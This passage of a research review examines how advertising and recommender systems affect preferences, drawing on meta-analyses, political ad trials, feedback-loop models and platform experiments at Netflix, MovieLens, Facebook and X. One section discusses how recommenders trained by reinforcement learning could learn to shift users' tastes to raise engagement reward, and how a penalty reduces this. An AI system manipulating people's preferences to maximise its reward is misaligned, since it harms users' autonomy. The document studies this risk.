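Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), in *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, reached a similar figure from the published literature. They collected 538 elasticities and corrected them for publication bias and other distortions, partly with the same kind of regression that Ye and colleagues used. The corrected average was 0.0008 for immediate sales and 0.03 in the long term, less than a fifth of what earlier reviews had reported. Internet advertising had the highest elasticity of any medium.

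Companies may spend heavily on advertising even when it loses money, so their spending is weak evidence that repetition is powerful. Shapiro and colleagues estimate that for more than 80% of the brands they studied, the advertising in a given week cost more than it earned, if advertising in all other weeks stayed the same. The whole schedule of advertising earned more than not advertising at all for only about a third of the brands. They suggest that managers may have trusted research that overstated the effects of advertising, or may have feared for their careers if their advertising proved unprofitable.

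These elasticities measure how sales respond to changes in advertising for brands that most shoppers already know, often while competitors are advertising too. Advertising could raise sales of a new product much more. Even when sales rise, the advertising may only have told people that the product exists or reminded them to buy it, without changing what they like.

### Political advertising

In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements about well-known candidates during the 2016 American presidential campaign. They ran new experiments every week, for a total of 59 experiments with 34,000 people, some of whom saw an unrelated advertisement instead.

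*Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020)* reports that seeing a campaign advertisement moved people's ratings of its target by an average of 0.056 scale points in the intended direction. The effect on vote choice, 0.7 percentage points, was not distinguishable from zero. Attack advertisements worked no better than promotional ones, and effects did not clearly differ between Democrats, Republicans and independents. More than 90% of people who saw a campaign advertisement remembered seeing one, so inattention can't explain the small effects.

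The largest estimate for any advertisement in any week was 0.43 points, nearly eight times the average. If 59 separate teams had run these experiments and journals had published only the significant results, political advertising would look far more powerful than it is.

People in these experiments watched advertisements as part of a survey, so the results don't show what weeks of repetition would do. They also provide little evidence of how long the effects last. Earlier studies by Alan Gerber and others, and by Seth Hill and others, found that the effects of political messages fade quickly, which would limit how much they could build up over a long campaign.

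In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) tested sustained exposure by replacing all the political advertisements in some users' feeds with other advertisements for the six weeks before the 2020 presidential election. The trial covered 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Removing the political advertisements had no detectable effect on polarization, political knowledge, turnout or how favourably people viewed the candidates, either overall or among Democrats and Republicans separately.

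Most of the presidential advertisements on the two platforms went to the candidates' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. Such advertisements are unlikely to change many minds, so the trial is weaker evidence about a campaign that repeatedly targets undecided voters. It is also limited evidence about obscure candidates, because by the autumn of 2020 almost every American had an opinion of Donald Trump and Joe Biden.

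## Mathematical models of users and recommenders changing each other

A recommender system adjusts what it shows according to how people respond, whereas in most of the experiments so far, researchers decided in advance how often people would see something. If what the system shows also changes people's tastes, the system and its users keep changing each other. Researchers model this loop with one rule for how exposure changes a user and another for how the system picks items, then work out how the user and the recommendations change over time.

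### Why changing users could pay

Suppose an app shows someone 100 clips a week, either all football or all cooking. She would watch 50 of the football clips to the end but only 40 of the cooking clips. A system that maximises only this week's full views would show her football. But suppose a week of cooking clips would make her like them more, so that she would then finish 70 a week. Over ten weeks, football produces 10 × 50 = 500 full views and cooking produces 40 + 9 × 70 = 670. A system that maximises full views over ten weeks would therefore show her cooking.

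Cooking gets more views than football only if the first week raises her completion rate for cooking from 40% to more than 51%. If the rate rises to 42%, cooking gets 40 + 9 × 42 = 418 views, and the system does better by showing her football, which she already prefers. If the two options were nearly equal at the start, a smaller change could make cooking the better choice, but the system would gain less from that change.

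A platform could benefit more from users whose tastes match more of its content. Carroll and colleagues add that people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. Engineers increasingly train recommenders with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Such software could learn to change users' tastes in ways that increase its reward, even if no one intended it to.

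Some researchers have proposed keeping recommenders short-sighted to remove this incentive, but a short-sighted system can still change people. In the example, it shows football every week, and if watching football makes her like it more, her preferences change even though the system never took that effect into account.

### How users would have changed anyway

People's tastes also change without a recommender, so Carroll and colleagues needed a baseline. The ideal baseline would be people who could consider all the available content and had full control over how their tastes developed. No such people exist, so the researchers used a recommender that picks items at random and called the changes under it "natural preference shifts".

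Their method starts with records of what a platform offered people and what they chose. A neural network learns from these records to infer each person's current preferences and predict their next choice. The researchers then simulate a new recommender before anyone has used it. The recommender offers a list, the network predicts what the person picks, and the simulation adds that choice to the history and repeats the process. The researchers run the same simulation with the random recommender for comparison.

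Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. They represented each user's taste as a direction on a circle, with most users starting near 130°. At each of ten steps, users picked an item, usually one close to their taste, and then adopted a new preference. Users favoured preferences that the feed seemed likely to satisfy, an assumption adapted from an economic theory in which people partly choose what to want. The researchers also made users choose less erratically when their tastes were near 80°, and less erratically still near 270°, so a system could get more engagement from users with those tastes.

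Under the random recommender, users' preferences mostly drifted towards 80°. The system trained for long-run engagement shifted them towards 270°, as did the short-sighted one, but less strongly. The researchers scored users' choices by three sets of preferences: the ones users had at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed under the random recommender.

| System | Score by current preferences | By starting preferences | By natural preferences |
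|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run system performed best when judged by the preferences it had helped to create, but users' choices had about zero value when judged by the preferences they started with. Penalizing the system for moving users away from their starting and natural preferences corrected most of this problem. The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30%, a loss that a company might be reluctant to accept.

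The experiment shows that the method can detect such a shift when one exists. It provides little evidence of how often one occurs, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive. They also acknowledge that the penalty can discourage harmless changes. For example, a feed that introduced someone to a hobby they came to love could score badly, because a random feed might never have led them to it.

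### When liking feeds on itself

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a simpler model that can be solved by hand. A person's taste p and an item q are both arrows of length 1, and their product p·q, the cosine of the angle between them, measures how much the person likes the item. This affinity runs from −1 to 1. Each viewing replaces p with

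p + η(p·q)q

and then rescales the result to length 1. The number η, or step size, sets how far one viewing moves the person. People move towards items they like and away from items they dislike.

Suppose a viewer has an affinity of 0.5 for a cooking clip, which corresponds to an angle θ of 60°. Her taste has a part that points along q, with length 0.5, and a part at right angles to it, with length 0.87. A viewing multiplies the first part by 1 + η and leaves the second alone. The tangent of the angle is the second part divided by the first, so it shrinks by a factor of 1/(1 + η), and rescaling doesn't affect it. After n viewings,

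tan θₙ = tan θ₀ / (1 + η)ⁿ

The tangent of 60° is 1.73. If η = 0.1, twenty viewings divide this tangent by 6.73, leaving an angle of about 14° and an affinity of 0.97. If η = 0.001, twenty viewings divide it by only 1.02, and her affinity rises to 0.51.

| η | Affinity after 20 viewings | Viewings needed to reach 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.97 | about 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | about 190 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | about 1,900 |

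The same equation can therefore describe both someone who becomes devoted to cooking in an evening and someone who hardly changes in a week. Dean and Morgenstern don't estimate η, and they leave open how to learn such dynamics from data. The last column also assumes that nothing pulls her taste back between viewings.

Dean and Morgenstern also analyse a version in which people become less sensitive as they see more. In one case, η equals 1 divided by the number of clips a person has already seen. For someone who has seen 1,000 clips, η starts at 0.001 and keeps falling, so reaching 0.97 takes about 5,900 more viewings, compared with 1,900 if η stayed at 0.001.

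If the model is right, a platform needs to know very little about a person to get them to like what it recommends. It can find any item they like slightly and keep showing it until they like it a lot. If there are fewer items than users, and each person's taste moves towards the nearest item, people who started with different tastes end up with similar ones, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse". They also show that a platform could avoid this by recommending a suitable random mix of items, which can keep a person's taste roughly where it started if the catalogue is varied enough and the platform knows their initial taste. Always showing the closest item would still pull their taste towards it.

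The model fits the experimental evidence poorly in some respects. It predicts that repetition can't make people like things they feel neutral about, because a viewing adds nothing when affinity is zero. Zajonc's participants started out almost neutral about his nonsense words, but repetition raised their ratings. The model also predicts that an affinity of −0.5 falls to −0.97 after twenty viewings at η = 0.1, but repetition didn't make people like the negative words in Mrkva and Van Boven's experiment any less.

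Because p always has length 1, a person can come to like one thing more only by moving away from something else. Suppose football lies at right angles to cooking, and the viewer's affinity for football starts at 0.87. After twenty cooking clips at η = 0.1, it has dropped to 0.25, even though she has seen no football. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2023), in *Ex2Vec*, object to a related model on these grounds, pointing out that people can like both the Beatles and the Rolling Stones.

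### Preference amplification

In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues at Facebook (2021) reach a similar conclusion about feedback loops. They assume that users drift slightly towards recommended items that suit them and away from those that don't. Under this assumption, users' tastes never settle. Someone who slightly favours one category is shown more of it, comes to favour it more, and is then shown still more. In their simulations, the chance that a user likes an item moves towards 1 if the user favoured it at the start and towards 0 otherwise. They call this preference amplification.

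In these models, users' preferences change faster when the system nearly always shows the highest-scoring items than when it chooses more randomly. Harmful content can also change preferences when it makes up only a small share of what is available, as long as the user has some initial interest in it.

The drift is an assumption here too. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, criticise the underlying model because in it the system's estimate of a user's preferences directly changes the real ones, which may not be how recommendations affect people. They add that audits of real systems haven't found the strong extremism that such models predict.

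Bhagat and colleagues also describe a live experiment on a large video recommender. They lowered the ranking of videos with borderline nudity for people who consistently saw a lot of them, and those people's overall engagement rose by 2%. The result suggests that a platform can reduce such content without losing engagement. But the experiment only tested a remedy and didn't measure whether the videos had changed anyone's tastes.

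### When repetition breeds boredom

Other models assume that people eventually tire of what they see repeatedly. Knight's *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job* describes a 2026 model from the *Journal of Cultural Economics* in which enjoyment of a style rises and then falls with repeated exposure (an inverted U).

Given this curve, a platform can drop a new style too early and play a familiar one too long. Suppose a listener would rate an unfamiliar style 3 out of 10 at first and 8 after fifteen songs, while her rating of a familiar style is 6 and falling. A platform that tries the new style for only five songs will drop it and return to the familiar one. In Knight's example, a recommender that tested hip-hop on disco and funk fans in 1978 would have found low engagement and stopped promoting it before the fans could grow to like it.

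In Knight's model, this can happen for either of two reasons. A platform may understand how familiarity works but plan only weeks or months ahead, while tastes take years to develop. Or it may wrongly treat engagement as a fixed sign of quality, without realising that its own past recommendations made some styles familiar and others stale. In that case, it can become very accurate at predicting how people respond to the feed it gives them, but it never finds out how they would have responded to a different one.

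Dolan (2026), in *Recommendation algorithms might be making your entertainment boring, new research suggests*, reports that a system that makes this mistake eventually stops trying new things. It may alternate between a good item that it has overplayed and a mediocre one, without discovering that a rest would make the good one enjoyable again. Knight also ran 1,000 simulated trials. Moderate prediction errors made listeners better off in the long run by giving them new styles and a break from old ones, but large errors made them worse off.

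Both Knight's model and Dean and Morgenstern's can produce a narrow feed, so a narrow feed is not evidence for either. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, the viewer likes cooking more and more, while in Knight's she tires of it and may never develop the tastes she could have had. A platform could therefore use repetition to maintain a viewer's taste if Dean and Morgenstern's model is right, but if Knight's is right, repetition would eventually drive her away from it.

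Sguerra and colleagues fitted a model of boredom to listening records from Deezer, which gives the model a firmer basis than those whose parameters are assumed. In the model, each play moves a song closer to the listener, by an amount that varies between listeners and fades with time. As the song gets closer, the listener's interest in it rises and then falls, but their other tastes don't change.

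The records cover songs released in August 2022. People played most of a song on about 62% of first encounters, whether they went on to encounter it a few times or dozens of times. Interest only declined among people who encountered a song 5 to 16 times in total, but rose and then fell among those who encountered it more often. Some of this difference probably reflects people's own choices, because listeners who grow to like a song play it more. The model can help predict who will replay a song, but it doesn't measure how much repetition by a recommender changes taste.

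Salvador (2026), in *Highly accurate streaming recommendations can still leave users bored*, notes that Knight's model uses no data from any platform. Researchers could still test the model's prediction that people should tire of algorithmic playlists sooner than of playlists chosen by human editors.

### Putting numbers into the models

Models like these can show that a harmful outcome is possible without anyone intending it, and can identify which designs make it more likely. For example, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio find in *Ranking for engagement* that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation in their model.

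These models can also reveal problems that a company's usual measurements would miss. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that keeps a user's taste moving by showing only items that lie in the direction the taste has just moved. When users' tastes could change, it beat a standard recommender on both engagement and variety. A company that tracked only those two measures would count it as an improvement, even though it worked by shifting users' tastes.

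A model can't show how large an effect is unless its parameters come from evidence. Curmei and colleagues model mere exposure by assuming that each exposure closes a fixed fraction γ of the gap between a person's taste and the item. In their main simulations γ is 0.1, so twenty exposures close 88% of the gap. They cite an experiment with pictures of invented products, in which each exposure raised ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, or by 0.03 points when the exposures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

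If we assume that ratings start at the midpoint of 4 and can rise to 7, those gains correspond roughly to γ values of 0.07 and 0.01. In Van Dessel and colleagues' experiment, among people who remembered which food brand had appeared more often, ten showings beyond the second added only 0.04 points on a nine-point scale, which gives a γ of about 0.001. Twenty exposures would close 75% of the gap at the highest of these values, 18% at the middle one and 2% at the lowest.

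Even these figures come from ratings people gave soon after seeing the same item several times. Nobody has established the right value for a feed that shows similar but different clips over months, and Curmei and colleagues leave estimating such models from real data to future work.

More elaborate models have the same problem. In *Algorithmic Drift*, Coppolillo, Mungari and colleagues (2024) add users' resistance to recommendations and their habit of relying on them, but test the model on synthetic data. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) adds the influence of friends, again with numbers the researchers chose. Each addition makes the simulated users more realistic but introduces another quantity that researchers have to measure.

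Small values of η are hard to measure. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, twenty viewings at η = 0.001 raise an affinity of 0.5 by 0.0075. If affinities vary across people with an SD of 0.3, that shift is 0.025 SD, and an experiment would need about 12,000 people per group to distinguish it from zero. Few laboratories can recruit 24,000 people, but a large platform can assign that many users to different feeds. At η = 0.1, the shift would be about 1.6 SD, which even a small experiment should detect.

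## Trials on entertainment, shopping and news recommenders

Video and streaming companies can run trials on that scale, and some routinely do. But they mostly record what people watch, which can change for weeks without any change in what people like.

### A sleep campaign that increased late-night viewing

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips, mostly under thirty seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analysed the campaign as a randomised experiment. The platform assigned 10% of its users to the campaign and the rest to a control group, and the researchers followed 100,000 people from each group for about nine weeks.

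The platform didn't force anyone to watch the reminders. For users in the campaign group, it added a constant b to the score of every reminder clip between 1 and 5 a.m.:

score = usual score + b

The bonus stopped once a reminder had appeared in a user's feed, so each user got at most one boosted clip, on a platform that serves the average user about 400 videos a day. In the campaign group, 18.5% of people received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

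The campaign backfired. While it ran, the campaign group spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 and 5 a.m. than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. These are intention-to-treat effects, and the campaign raised the share of people who received a reminder by only about 16 percentage points, so the effect on the people it reached must have been about six times as large. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use among those people nearly doubled. That is a surprisingly large effect for one short clip and needs replicating on another platform.

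Late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the week after the campaign and 3.6% higher after eight weeks. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks, after which the difference was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Luo and colleagues think that the recommender learned something from the way people responded to the reminders. Suppose a viewer would be happiest if half her feed were celebrity content, but the system estimates her preference at 20% and serves her that much. She sees few celebrity clips, so her behaviour gives the system little reason to revise its estimate. In a simplified version of their model,

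new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true preference

where ω is larger when her recent behaviour is more informative. With invented numbers, an ordinary week with ω = 0.1 moves the estimate from 0.20 to 0.23. If the platform changes her feed only when the estimate moves by more than 0.05, her feed stays the same. A week with a reminder might have ω = 0.4, which moves the estimate to 0.32. The platform then changes her feed, and she watches more because it suits her better. Her true preference is 0.5 throughout.

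The model assumes fixed tastes, so only the data can provide evidence that they didn't change. Random assignment shows that the campaign caused the extra viewing. Because the bonus had ended, the extra viewing in later weeks must reflect a lasting change in either the users or what the system showed them.

In the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the campaign group's feeds than in the control group's, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. The gains were largest in categories that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment. The changes were small in absolute terms. Gaming, for example, went from 3.92% of the average feed to about 4.07%.

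But a change of taste could have shifted the feeds in the same way. If the reminders had made people keener on celebrities, they would have watched more celebrity clips, and the system would have responded by serving more of them. Luo and colleagues therefore separated what the system offered from how people responded:

videos played = videos recommended × share of recommended videos played

The share of clips people played rose in almost every category, including fitness and the humanities. If people had become keener on celebrities, it should have risen most in categories related to celebrity content, but the increase had no clear relation to such content. The researchers conclude that the system had also become better at choosing clips within each category. Time spent on live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same, which is evidence against another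 explanation they considered, that people had grown more attached to the app.

Luo and colleagues also argue that persuasion would have faded sooner, but this argument is weaker because a real change of taste would last too.

Relearning by the algorithm is the most likely explanation, but the evidence has gaps. When a system serves more of a category, the extra clips are often poorer matches, which lowers the share people play and could hide a modest increase in their taste for it. Some people may also have formed a habit of watching short videos late at night. The researchers expected the feeds to change most for people who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not reliable. The researchers also did not survey users about what they liked.

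The platform could have settled much of this by adding a third group that saw the reminder but whose responses the system didn't learn from. Any lasting increase in that group's viewing would have come from the users themselves.

### Visibility and viewing on Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week trial at Netflix that randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. Each group's recommendations included more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from a random selection of other titles.

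They report the results as diversion ratios, which measure where the viewing lost by the demoted titles went. For example, if the demoted titles lose 1,000 viewers a day and a promoted comedy gains 30, the comedy's diversion ratio is 3%. Some of the lost viewing doesn't move to another title, because people don't watch Netflix that day.

Random assignment means the groups had similar tastes at the start, so differences in what they watched show the effect of making titles more or less visible. They don't show whether tastes changed, because the groups were still seeing different recommendations when Netflix recorded their viewing. To find that out, Netflix would have to give all eight groups the same recommendations afterwards and check whether they still chose differently.

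Zielnicki and colleagues used the trial mainly to test a statistical model of how two million users choose what to watch. The model gives each title an appeal to each user, plus a bonus when Netflix recommends it. Its predicted diversion ratios correlated at 0.86 with the measured ones. The table starts from an invented figure, that 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a typical recommended title on a given day without a recommendation. The other figures follow from the model's estimates.

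| Viewers per 1,000 users | Title not recommended | Title recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Average users | 1 | 3 |
| Users whom Netflix targets | 16 | 30 |

A recommendation triples the average user's chance of watching the title. The users Netflix targets are 30 times as likely to watch it after a recommendation as the average user is without one. About half of that difference exists because the targeted users would be 16 times as likely as the average user to watch the title even if neither received a recommendation. Most of the rest arises because the targeted users also respond more strongly to the recommendation.

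This suggests that Netflix mostly finds people who are already inclined to like a title. However, the model infers a user's current preferences from their whole viewing history, which past recommendations influenced. If those recommendations had changed someone's taste, the model would treat the new taste as the user's own. Zielnicki and colleagues say they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past choices from stable differences between people.

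They also simulated worse recommenders. Random recommendations reduced the chance that someone watched anything on a given day by 16%, and showing everyone the same popular titles reduced it by 12%. The real reductions might be larger, since people would probably come to trust such recommendations less. Even so, recommendations seem to affect which titles people watch much more than whether they watch anything.

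### Recommendations and expectations on MovieLens

MovieLens is a non-commercial website that recommends films but doesn't stream them. In *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022) took the 750 unseen films that each user was predicted to like most and randomly divided them into three sets. They recommended films only from the first set. They asked users about films from the first and second sets, showing just the title and poster, and left the third set alone. The main analysis covered 1,006 users over about six months.

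Users watched 1.2% of the films in the third set. Asking about a film raised the chance that they watched it by 0.2 percentage points, while recommending it raised the chance by 1.8 points. Bringing a film to people's attention therefore accounted for little of the recommendation's effect.

The researchers also asked users how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen, and how certain they were. When people were unsure about a film, a recommendation made them more certain and moved their expected rating towards the site's prediction. This is a change of belief about how well a film suits a person's existing taste. Watching a film also made people more certain about similar films, but the researchers found no such effect from recommendations alone.

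Expected ratings are useful because they cover films the site never recommended, so they don't depend only on what people were led to watch. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) describes how to collect more of them. But the trial wasn't designed to test heavy repetition, and its participants had all rated more than 100 films, so many probably had settled tastes.

### News and music trials that measured attitudes

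In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner asked people directly about their news preferences. They recruited 200 people online, who said which of 12 topics they liked and saved at least five articles from a feed. After 48 hours, the 166 who returned got a new feed. About half of them got a feed in which 70% of the articles resembled those they had saved, and the others got one in which 30% did.

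Average clicks fell from 5.85 to 5.51 in the group with mostly similar articles and from 5.75 to 4.06 in the group with less similar articles. Kasangu and colleagues call the difference between these declines not significant, but their p-value of 0.045 is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and is better read as weak evidence that the less similar feed reduced clicking. The two groups were about equally satisfied with the articles they chose.

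People's interest in the 12 topics hardly changed over the 48 hours. But they retook the topic survey before seeing the second feed, so their answers can't show any effect of whether that feed was similar or dissimilar to what they had saved. At most, the answers show that interests stayed stable for two days after one short session. Even if the survey had come after the second feed, groups of 81 and 85 people would have been too small to distinguish a difference below about 0.3 SD from no difference.

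Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, followed people for longer and measured their attitudes after the exposure stopped. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Spain and Portugal who didn't often listen to electronic music. After four weeks without recommendations from the researchers, participants listened to a three-minute mix every weekday for four weeks. One group heard 20 genres of electronic music, and the other heard only trance. The researchers then gave them no recommendations for another four weeks.

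Participants rated their openness to electronic music by saying how often they would be willing to listen to an hour of it, from never (0) to every day (5). Openness increased slightly during the weeks of listening. A random score from the end of this period was higher than a random score from before it about 54% of the time, counting ties as half. A month after the listening stopped, the increase was no longer statistically significant. Scores on a reaction-time test of automatic associations moved slightly in the other direction, from mildly positive towards neutral.

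Even the small increase is hard to attribute to the music, because both groups heard electronic music and there was no group without it. Answering the same questions every week might alone have changed people's answers. The group that heard more genres opened the full playlists more often, so variety seems to have made people more curious. But that group didn't like the mixes any more than the trance group did, and openness changed by about the same amount in both groups.

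In a final survey, participants said they had become more open to electronic music. They remembered being roughly neutral about it before the study, but the median participant had then been willing to listen to an hour of it twice a week. They apparently misremembered, so surveys about past tastes are poor evidence of change.

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, gave people a tool for exploring a genre of their choice. Over six weeks, the tracks they played most on Spotify became somewhat closer to that genre. Because people chose the genre themselves, they may already have been developing an interest in it. Spotify's recommender could also have responded to their new listening by recommending more of the same.

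### Shopping trials and rating records

In a shopping trial that Kasangu and colleagues describe, Lee and Hosanagar randomly varied whether customers got personalised recommendations across several product categories. Recommendations made overall sales less diverse. According to Porcaro and colleagues, people explored new products, but many explored the same ones. Customers' purchases can become more alike in this way even if their tastes don't, because people can only buy products they know about.

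Rating records cover longer periods but lack random assignment. Porcaro and colleagues cite a MovieLens study by Nguyen and others, in which users who followed recommendations ended up watching more varied films than users who didn't. But the two groups may have differed to begin with, for instance if those who followed recommendations were already more adventurous.

*Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (2019) proposes a measure of "barrier to exit", the effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. The paper uses MovieLens data to calculate this from how fast a user's ratings in each category change over time. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023) applies the measure to book ratings on Amazon.

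A serious weakness of the measure is that it can't separate the effect of recommendations from other reasons ratings may change slowly. It uses people's ratings but not what Amazon showed them. Someone may give thrillers high ratings for years because she likes thrillers or is working through a long series.

### A trial that could separate taste from availability

*Feedback-Driven Gradual Discovery for Expanding Musical Preferences* (2025) describes the evidence as mixed and inconclusive on whether recommenders reinforce preferences. Larger versions of the trials above would not settle the question, because none combined lasting exposure, an equal choice afterwards and a separate measure of beliefs.

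A trial that did so might start with two categories that a user feels lukewarm about, such as woodworking and sailing. The platform would choose one at random and fill 10% of her feed with it for eight weeks, leaving the other's share unchanged. The recommender would learn from responses as usual for half the users and ignore responses to the promoted category for the other half.

After the eight weeks, the promotion would stop and everyone would spend a few sessions on an identical feed with equal numbers of new clips from each category. Users would rate clips that nobody had recommended to them and say how good and how useful they expected videos on each subject to be, much as MovieLens users did with films. The researchers would repeat all this three months later and add a choice outside the app, such as between a free woodworking magazine and a free sailing magazine.

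If woodworking was the promoted category and users lost interest as soon as the promotion ended, they had probably watched it only because it was there. Alternatively, they might have kept watching more of it in their personal feeds, but only where the recommender had been free to learn, and chosen it no more often than sailing on the identical feed. That would mean the algorithm had changed, not their tastes, which is what Luo and colleagues think happened in the sleep campaign.

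If users chose woodworking more often on the identical feed, their tastes might have changed, but they might also have learned that the videos were better or more useful than they had assumed. The expected ratings would help distinguish these explanations. The strongest evidence for a change of taste would be if users liked unfamiliar woodworking clips more and still chose the subject three months later, even though their beliefs about it had hardly changed.

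With separate groups, such a trial would need about 6,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD. A large platform could assign that many, but it would have to persuade them to answer surveys months later. Kasangu and colleagues lost 17% of their participants in two days. The identical feed would also reduce viewing on the platform, because it would suit most people less well than their usual one.

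## Trials of social media feeds and political attitudes

Most trials of entertainment recommenders recorded what people watched but not their opinions. Political trials on social media usually include attitude surveys, so researchers can see how opinions change when feeds do. Academics ran the largest of these trials with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, in the United States around the 2020 presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could reject a proposed design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor the findings.

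### The 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, gave some users a chronological feed for three months in a trial of about 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But their political knowledge, positions on issues and affective polarization (the gap between how warmly they felt towards their own party and the other one) did not change significantly.

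Another trial, which Princeton SPIA also describes, removed all reshared posts from some people's Facebook feeds for three months. These users saw much less political news and ended up knowing less about current events, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

A third trial came closer to testing whether repeated exposure to one political side matters. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) studied 23,377 Facebook users and, for about half of them, lowered the ranking of all content from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. These sources supplied 53.7% of what the control group saw and 36.2% of what the treatment group saw, or 143 and 92 posts respectively on a typical day.

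People who saw less of their own side did not cool towards it, though they should have if relative exposure strongly affected political liking. On seven of the eight main measures, including affective polarization and ideological extremity, the estimated effect was within 0.03 SD of zero. The exception was a measure of how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology, which rose by 0.056 SD. Critics of echo chambers would expect it to fall. Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight measures.

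The change in political exposure was smaller than these percentages suggest, because political posts make up only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user sees. At that rate, seeing 51 fewer like-minded posts a day would mean seeing only three or four fewer about politics. Most adults have also heard about both parties for years from television, friends and Facebook. If liking rises with the logarithm of exposure, as in Zajonc's experiments, a few more or fewer posts should make little difference.

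Nyhan and colleagues also warn that increasing exposure to like-minded sources might polarize people more than reducing it depolarizes them. They tested only a reduction because an increase seemed unethical. They also could not undo any effects Facebook had already had on its users before 2020. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the trials were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarization, though it gives other reasons to doubt that social media has.

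### Switching the algorithm on at X

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on and of switching it off in the same experiment. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed, which reordered those posts and added others. Without X's involvement, the researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

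About three quarters of these people had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and the rest had been using the chronological one. The assignment therefore created two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed, some stayed there and others switched the algorithm on. Among the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed, some stayed and others switched it off. In simplified form, the researchers estimated

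opinion = α + β₁ × (switched on) + β₂ × (switched off) + β₃ × (started on the algorithm) + controls

β₁ compares people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and β₂ compares people who switched it off with people who stayed on the algorithmic feed. If switching off exactly reversed the effect of switching on, β₂ would equal −β₁.

Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current political news into one index, on which higher scores mean more conservative opinions. Switching the algorithm on raised the index by 0.12 SD, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. Switching it off also raised the index, by 0.02 SD, but this change was not distinguishable from zero. An effect of 0.12 SD means that a randomly chosen person who switched the algorithm on had about a 53% chance of being more conservative than a randomly chosen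 person who didn't.

The index covered how people prioritized policy issues and their views on the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Ranking policy issues comes closest to stating a preference, because it compares one issue with another. People who switched the algorithm on gave more priority to issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime (0.11 SD). The other questions mix attitudes with beliefs about what happened. Someone might think the Trump investigations are unacceptable because she likes Trump, or because she has read that prosecutors broke the rules.

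The raw averages show how the four groups compare.

| Opinion | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Republican priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thinks Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Negative towards Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

After seven weeks, people who had switched the algorithm on gave answers similar to those of people who had been using it all along. This suggests that the effect appears fairly quickly and then levels off. But the comparison is not randomised, because people had chosen their original feeds.

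Neither switch detectably changed party identification or affective polarization. The four outside experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) all considered the study rigorous. One of them, the philosopher Belén Laspra, noted that the algorithm seems to have shifted specific positions without converting anyone to another party.

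### Following new accounts

Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following accounts they had discovered through it. Suppose an algorithm introduces the cooking viewer to a pasta cook and she follows him. If she later switches to a chronological feed, she still sees his recipes, because that feed shows every account she follows.

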